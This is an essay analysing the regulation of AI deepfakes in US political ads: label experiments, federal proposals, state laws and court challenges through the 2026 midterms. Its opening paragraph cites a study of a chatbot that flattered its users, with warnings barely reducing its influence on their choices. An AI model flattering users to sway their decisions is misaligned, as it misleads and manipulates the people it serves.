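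A label does little about that danger, because a voter can know that a machine is writing and still believe its promises. Evidence from outside politics supports this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI notice made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on whether people followed its advice. Holding campaigns responsible for what their chatbots promise would address the problem more directly.

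### Applying the rules

Some of Barack Obama's opponents darkened his skin in photographs. Such an edit is ugly, but it doesn't invent an event, so it would probably not need a label. Weiner and Norden thought that restricting such changes would be hard to defend in court. A 2020 Trump ad altered three photographs of Joe Biden to make him look alone and in hiding. That ad would probably need a label, even though it used no AI, because it gave viewers a false idea of what Biden had been doing.

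Suppose a PAC runs an attack ad in which the cloned voice of a candidate it opposes confesses to taking bribes. The PAC would have to label the ad, but could then run it up to election day. The candidate could sue for defamation, but would have to prove that the PAC knew the confession was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and the case would probably end long after the vote.

A real ad from 2023 is harder to classify. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections* (McIsaac, 2024) describes how a PAC supporting Ron DeSantis used an AI copy of Trump's voice to read out words that Trump had written on social media but never spoken. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the ad leaves viewers with a "significantly" different understanding.

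A fake video of a closed polling place, posted three days before an election to keep people at home, would be illegal regardless of who made it or how it was labelled. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the person who posted it knew it was false and meant to deter voters. People who forwarded it in good faith would commit no offence, and the video would keep spreading. A quick public correction would probably protect more voters in those three days than the threat of a penalty.

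### Do labels work?

The best-known experiment on these labels is *In Disclaimers We Trust* (2024), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which is separate from the Brennan Center. About 1,000 people watched ads for invented candidates in local races. Some ads carried Michigan's label, which states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or actions that never occurred. Some carried Florida's label, which discloses the use of generative AI, and others had no label.

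Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the research, described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Labels slightly lowered ratings of the candidates whose ads carried them. This happened when the viewer belonged to the candidate's party or the candidate had no stated party, perhaps because people already rated the other party's candidates too low for a label to matter. Labels on attack ads lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target. As many as 37 percent of viewers could not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

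This partly supports the Center's case for labels, since a penalty for the attacker gives campaigns a reason not to make deceptive ads. But the label did not help the person under attack. If the same held for the invented confession, voters would think less of the PAC but no better of its victim.

Viewers who saw Michigan's label tended to assume that someone had used ordinary video editing, and the Center's preferred wording also says "manipulated" without mentioning AI. That word is accurate for a rule that covers every kind of editing, but it may not tell voters that a voice or face is synthetic. Participants were also least supportive of requiring labels only on deceptive uses of AI, which is close to the Center's approach. Those in both parties preferred labels on any use, even a harmless one, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

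A newer experiment suggests a problem with that preference. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that viewers' approval fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Many people missed the disclaimer when it was in small type, and larger type reduced trust.

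The result is plausible, although political consultants have an interest in showing that labels are harmful. It supports the Center's high threshold, under which an ordinary ad would carry no label. Opponents of labels could also use it as evidence in court, since a label that makes voters distrust a truthful ad is a real burden on speech.

Labels on written messages seem to do less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant change in how persuasive policy arguments were, although nearly 95 percent of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, 2025) found lower perceived accuracy but limited effects beyond that. These results may not carry over to deepfakes, because a video of a confession is worthless as evidence once viewers know it is fake,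 whereas an argument for a policy can be just as good when a machine wrote it.

The laws have had little visible effect on how much AI content campaigns produce. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran detection tools on the websites, X posts and emails of candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025, drawing on a list of 12,977 people. AI content rose, and campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. Candidates in states with deepfake laws used modestly less of it in federal races, but not in state and city races. The undisclosed use was not necessarily illegal, because most of the laws cover only deceptive material and a candidate's AI-written biography needs no label. The researchers studied text and still images, so their results provide little evidence about fake audio and video.

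### The R Street Institute's objections

McIsaac, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that either labels or bans will achieve much. He expects established campaigns to comply and people who set out to confuse voters to ignore the rules. He also fears that cautious campaigns will label everything, so that the labels no longer help voters pick out deceptive content. He thinks limits on AI-generated speech may violate the First Amendment. He would rather see election officials become trusted sources of information and teach voters to recognise fakes.

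The Center's best reply on compliance is that campaigns and PACs are worth regulating even if the law can't reach foreign governments and anonymous pranksters. Campaigns and PACs have the money to show a fake to millions of people, and even McIsaac expects them to obey. Platform labels could identify some of the fakes made by others. But McIsaac is right that a labelling law would not have stopped someone like Kramer, who used another person's phone number to hide his identity.

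Over-labelling looks like a smaller risk than it did in 2024. The Center's threshold helps prevent it, and the two ad experiments suggest that candidates lose support when their ads carry labels, so campaigns have a reason to leave them off. Regulators may have more trouble with campaigns that decide their fakes fall just below the threshold.

The Center agrees with McIsaac about voter education and has estimated that a national campaign would cost $126 million. The evidence on whether such education works is mixed, though, and education would not replace correcting a particular fake.

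### The federal proposals

None of the federal labelling proposals has become law. At the end of June 2026, the law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* that federal law did not yet regulate deepfakes in political advertising.

The FCC came closest to adopting its own rule. In July 2024, under its chair Jessica Rosenworcel, it proposed requiring radio and television stations to announce when a political ad contained AI-generated content and to record this in their public files. The rule would not have covered online ads. The Center filed a comment in support. Truthout's *As Election Day Nears, AI Deepfakes Are Spreading and Facing Little Oversight* predicted that the rule would come too late for that year's election, and the FCC had still not adopted it by the time Wiley wrote.

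The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to restrict deepfakes by candidates. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule and said that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applied regardless of the technology used. That ban might cover some cloned voices, but it doesn't require labels.

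The FCC and the FEC also disagreed about which of them had authority over AI in political ads. A Vanderbilt law paper, *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, proposes that the FCC handle robocalls, television and radio and that the FEC handle fraudulent misrepresentation. It notes that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, limits what agencies can do without clear authority from Congress.

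Congress has not granted that authority. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved two bills sponsored by the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned certain deepfakes of candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required labels. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, made the newest proposal in October 2026. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it would require simulated or altered video or audio of a candidate to carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol modelled on the copyright sign. That would cover the invented confession but not the fake polling place, which shows no candidate. If the proposal does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

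## State deepfake laws and the First Amendment in court

States have moved much faster than Congress. In November 2023, the Brennan Center found more than 50 AI laws in 30 states, but only California, Texas, Minnesota and Washington had any that dealt with elections. In *States Take the Lead on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Norden suggested that Congress look to the states for ideas.

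By August 2024 the Brennan Center had counted 19 states with election deepfake laws and 26 others that had considered them, according to the NBC News story *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*. It also warned that many of the new laws might face legal challenges or miss many forms of manipulated media. The Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (June 2025) put the number of states with such laws at 25. The Center's AI Legislation Tracker covers bills in Congress, not state laws.

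### Why the counts differ

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight had disclosure rules, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas had prohibitions. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states but lists Oregon as a fourth with a prohibition. The table of bills in Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows enacted laws in 33 states, including Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025.

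Some of the disagreement is about which laws to count. Virginia's governor vetoed two deepfake bills in 2025, so Public Citizen lists no enacted law there. But *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that a Virginia candidate could sue over an AI imitation under a law that protects people's likenesses.

California is hard to classify because it passed both kinds of law in September 2024. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content, while AB 2355 requires political committees to label ads that AI has generated or substantially altered, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) lists California among the states with prohibitions, but NCSL does not.

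Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reports that 29 states have deepfake laws in effect, excluding California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently blocked the laws.

### What the laws cover

The differences between the laws matter more to voters than the number of laws. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a disclosure rule aimed at attack ads. The Minnesota statute quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) applies to anyone who shares a deepfake, not just campaigns. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) explains that California's AB 2839 was broader still.

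| Law | Type | What it covers | When it applies | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 25 (2025) | Disclosure rule | AI content in ads meant to injure a candidate or party or otherwise deceive voters | 60 days before an election | Fines, with prison possible for repeat offenders |
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Prohibition | Realistic fakes of a person, shared without consent to injure a candidate or influence an election | 90 days before an election or party convention, and during absentee voting | Criminal penalties; state and local candidates lose their nomination or office |
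| Maryland (2026) | Prohibition | Realistic fakes of a person used to spread materially false information, for example to influence votes | All year | Up to $5,000 and five years in prison |
| California, AB 2839 (2024, struck down) | Prohibition | "Materially deceptive" content that someone created or modified digitally | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | Lawsuits by almost anyone who received the content |

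Some of these laws protect less than their descriptions suggest. Maryland's law applies only if a deepfake harms a voter, potential voter or ballot petition, or if its maker intended such harm. It does not define harm, and the Kansas Press Association article notes that misleading voters about a candidate would not automatically count. A deepfake of a candidate falsely confessing to bribery might therefore be legal in Maryland, although the state has one of the toughest penalties in the country.

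Maryland's law is stronger on false voting information. The state's top election administrator must issue a public correction when there is a credible report of it, and can ask a court to order its removal, though not from online services that host other people's posts. The correction requirement is close to what the Center recommends, and corrections can start before prosecutors have proved anyone's intent.

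Louisiana's disclosure rule, passed in June 2026, may require a label on a deepfake of a candidate for the state legislature, but it doesn't cover candidates for Congress or other federal offices.

Most of the laws apply only to fakes realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and many expressly exempt satire. According to MultiState, they typically also exempt news organisations and platforms.

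### California and Hawaii lose

The main challenge to California's law came from Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he released a mock campaign ad that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to say things she had never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning that it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called Musk's post misleading and signed a bill aimed at such videos, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

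In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked much of California's AB 2839 in October 2024, writing that it "unconstitutionally stifles the free and unfettered exchange of ideas" (quoted by the R Street Institute). In 2025 he struck the law down permanently on First Amendment grounds. Powers Gardner and Cleland explain that he found it too broad because it covered parody and satire, and because the state could have relied on counterspeech, meaning speech that corrects the falsehood.

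Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block political deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a satire site, X and others had argued that the law violated the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Mendez relied on Section 230 and did not decide the First Amendment question. The suits did not target AB 2355, California's labelling rule for political committees, so it appears to have survived.

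The Center had warned lawmakers about restricting parody and ordinary people's own posts. But the ruling on counterspeech is also a problem for the Center, because a candidate can always reply to a deepfake, and a judge who thinks a reply is enough could strike down almost any ban. The best answer is that a reply may come too late in the last days before a vote, which is an argument for limiting bans to a short period before elections.

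A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, also on First Amendment grounds. Wiley's lawyers say both states lost because their laws didn't exempt satire. NCSL counts Hawaii among the states with disclosure rules, so its law failed even though it allowed labelled deepfakes. In July the state passed a new law against using deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent, according to Axios.

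### Minnesota's law survives without a ruling on free speech

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's prohibition in *Kohls v. Ellison*, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's post. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a statement from Jeff Hancock, an expert on misinformation, who had used ChatGPT and cited a journal article that did not exist. The judge threw out the statement in January 2025 but refused the same day to block the law.

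The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026 without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. It held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires a real or threatened injury. Minnesota defines a deepfake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct. The court reasoned that a video labelled as parody does not meet that definition, so Kohls had nothing to fear from the law. It also found that he had not shown that the law discouraged others from sharing his work, since users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

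Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay justified refusing her an emergency order.

In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the title of Kohls's video but not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for accompanying labels. The objection has some merit, because a title can disappear when someone downloads and reposts a video, as Franson's case shows. The ruling therefore protects Kohls even though later viewers may not see the label. The ruling also blurs the line between a prohibition and a disclosure rule, because if a parody label takes a video outside the law, a defendant could argue that a prominent AI label should do the same.

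The Eighth Circuit denied the petition, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a separate suit by X. X's suit has also stalled over standing. The district court first paused X's constitutional claims and let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for that claim too, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* confirms that she did not address the First Amendment.

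X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Ellison asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Minnesota's law was therefore still in force for the midterms, but that is little evidence either way about whether it is constitutional. No judge has yet ruled on whether the law's 90-day window helps its defense, as Weiner and Norden had hoped it would.

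Texas's law also remains in force, mainly because it has not faced a comparable challenge. It covers only video, requires intent to deceive, and applies during the 30 days before an election. But Powers Gardner and Cleland note that a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

### Montana tests the case for labels

As of early 2025, no federal court had blocked a disclosure rule for election deepfakes, according to the R Street Institute. The Montana ruling of September 2026 therefore tests the Center's main proposal more directly than the California ruling does.

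The dispute began with mailers from a political action committee, Accountability in State Government, whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel. In some, the committee had added pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to photographs of candidates. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) says the images criticised the candidates' voting records. The institute represents both Bartel and Kohls.

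Three of the candidates filed complaints. Shortly before a court hearing in August, Montana's election regulator moved to drop the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored the law, said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* that it "doesn't prohibit that from going up" and "just requires disclosure."

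Judge Susan Watters held that the promise to drop the complaints did not end the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She also held that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and would probably fail strict scrutiny. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law too broad for that purpose.

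The Center had expected courts to judge labelling rules by the milder test they use for campaign finance disclosure. Watters instead applied strict scrutiny, which is a serious setback for that argument, although hers is a preliminary ruling by one district judge. Part of the problem may be specific to Montana's law, which singles out content meant to injure a candidate or party or to deceive voters, so a flattering deepfake could escape the labelling requirement more easily than a hostile one. The Center's proposal covers both, which should help against a charge of viewpoint discrimination. But it still applies only to certain political content, so another judge could also apply strict scrutiny.

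The mailers also show how hard the Center's threshold would be to apply. Few people would take the ten-dollar bills literally, but a reader could easily mistake an added pride flag for part of a real photograph. An official would have to decide whether the flag was misleading enough to need a label, and the candidate and the committee would surely disagree.

Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA*, which limited judges' power to block a law for everyone. Other Montana campaigns still had to label their ads.

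### The attempt to freeze state laws

In 2025, Congress nearly barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, through a provision in that year's budget bill. States that refused would have risked losing federal money, although the Senate's rules adviser limited the threat to $500 million in new funding. Supporters, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks, wanted to spare companies from differing state rules that could slow the country in its competition with China.

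The Center objected to federal law preempting, or overriding, state laws without federal rules to replace them. Congress had overridden state rules before, for example in aviation and medical device safety, but had created national standards in their place. The Center estimated that the freeze could stop enforcement of more than 149 laws in over 40 states.

The Brennan Center answered the patchwork argument with its own review of laws that NCSL had tracked since 2019. Most of these laws punished people who misused AI and placed few demands on the companies that built it, so suspending them would give those companies little relief. This is a good answer for election deepfake laws, which mainly concern people who make or share ads. It is weaker for future laws, because the Center also wanted states to pass strong rules for developers. The Center acknowledged that the provision might not have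 applied to deepfake laws at all, because its wording was unclear about whether it covered rules for users.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The number of states with political deepfake laws rose from 21 to 28 that year, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025).

The White House then turned to the courts, with a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the department can sue or support companies that do. It backed Musk's company xAI against a Minnesota law on tools that make fake nude images. A federal judge refused to block that law in September 2026 (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The law does not concern campaigns, but the case shows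 that the administration is willing to oppose state deepfake laws.

### Enforcement in the 2026 midterms

Deepfakes appeared in the midterms despite the new laws. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads that campaigns and groups had made or enhanced with AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten carried no AI label, though some of those may not have needed one because the count includes harmless uses of AI.

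*AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes a criminal complaint against Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-generated ads showing his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed the complaint in September, more than 30 days before election day, but argued that the law's 30-day period should count back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads but called them "obvious parody".

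Goodwin's reading makes practical sense because a deepfake can mislead early voters long before election day. Minnesota addressed this problem in 2024 by extending its ban to the absentee voting period. But Texas's law is criminal, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Other candidates sent warning letters. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke told her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, to stop posting deepfakes of her. One showed her saying she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Van Orden answered with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". A Democratic candidate in North Carolina sent a similar letter over AI ads, although her state had no law against them.

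These episodes are too few to show how well the laws work. Some campaigns may have added labels or dropped a deepfake on their lawyers' advice, and nobody would have had reason to file a complaint. But in Texas and Wisconsin the candidates had to act themselves, after voters had already seen the fakes.

Los Angeles County's registrar said people had used AI to alter footage of ballot counting during California's June primary to support claims of fraud. A disclosure rule for campaign ads would do little about such false evidence, which, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland, now worries election officials more than fake candidate ads do.

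### Punishing the lie or the technology

Powers Gardner and Cleland published their article on election day, 3 November 2026. They argue that AI is a poor basis for a law because lawmakers cannot define it well. A narrow definition lets a liar switch to another tool, while a broad one might catch ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They would generally make conduct illegal only if it would also be illegal without AI. In their view, a robocall giving the wrong election date should break the same law whether the caller clones a voice or hires an actor.

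The Center agrees with much of this, and its own proposals treat edits made with Photoshop the same as those made with AI. But AB 2839 applied to all digitally altered content and still failed in court. Powers Gardner and Cleland concede this, and say what matters is whether a law is narrow enough to target actual harm without discouraging protected speech.

Powers Gardner and Cleland disagree with the Center about labels and want the same transparency rules for cloned voices and human impressionists. Under the Center's proposal, an ad with a cloned voice might need a label while the same ad with a skilled impressionist would not. Using the same rules for both would be more consistent, but it would either require labels on a much wider range of ads or mean that voters aren't told when a voice is synthetic.

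They would go further on fakes of candidates than the labels the Center now recommends. The conduct they say states could punish includes impersonating a candidate and inventing an endorsement, if the person knew the material was false and meant to deceive voters. A ban on impersonation would give prosecutors a clearer case against a campaign that released an invented confession, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the campaign meant to deceive voters. A campaign could fight that charge with Patrick's "obvious parody" defence.
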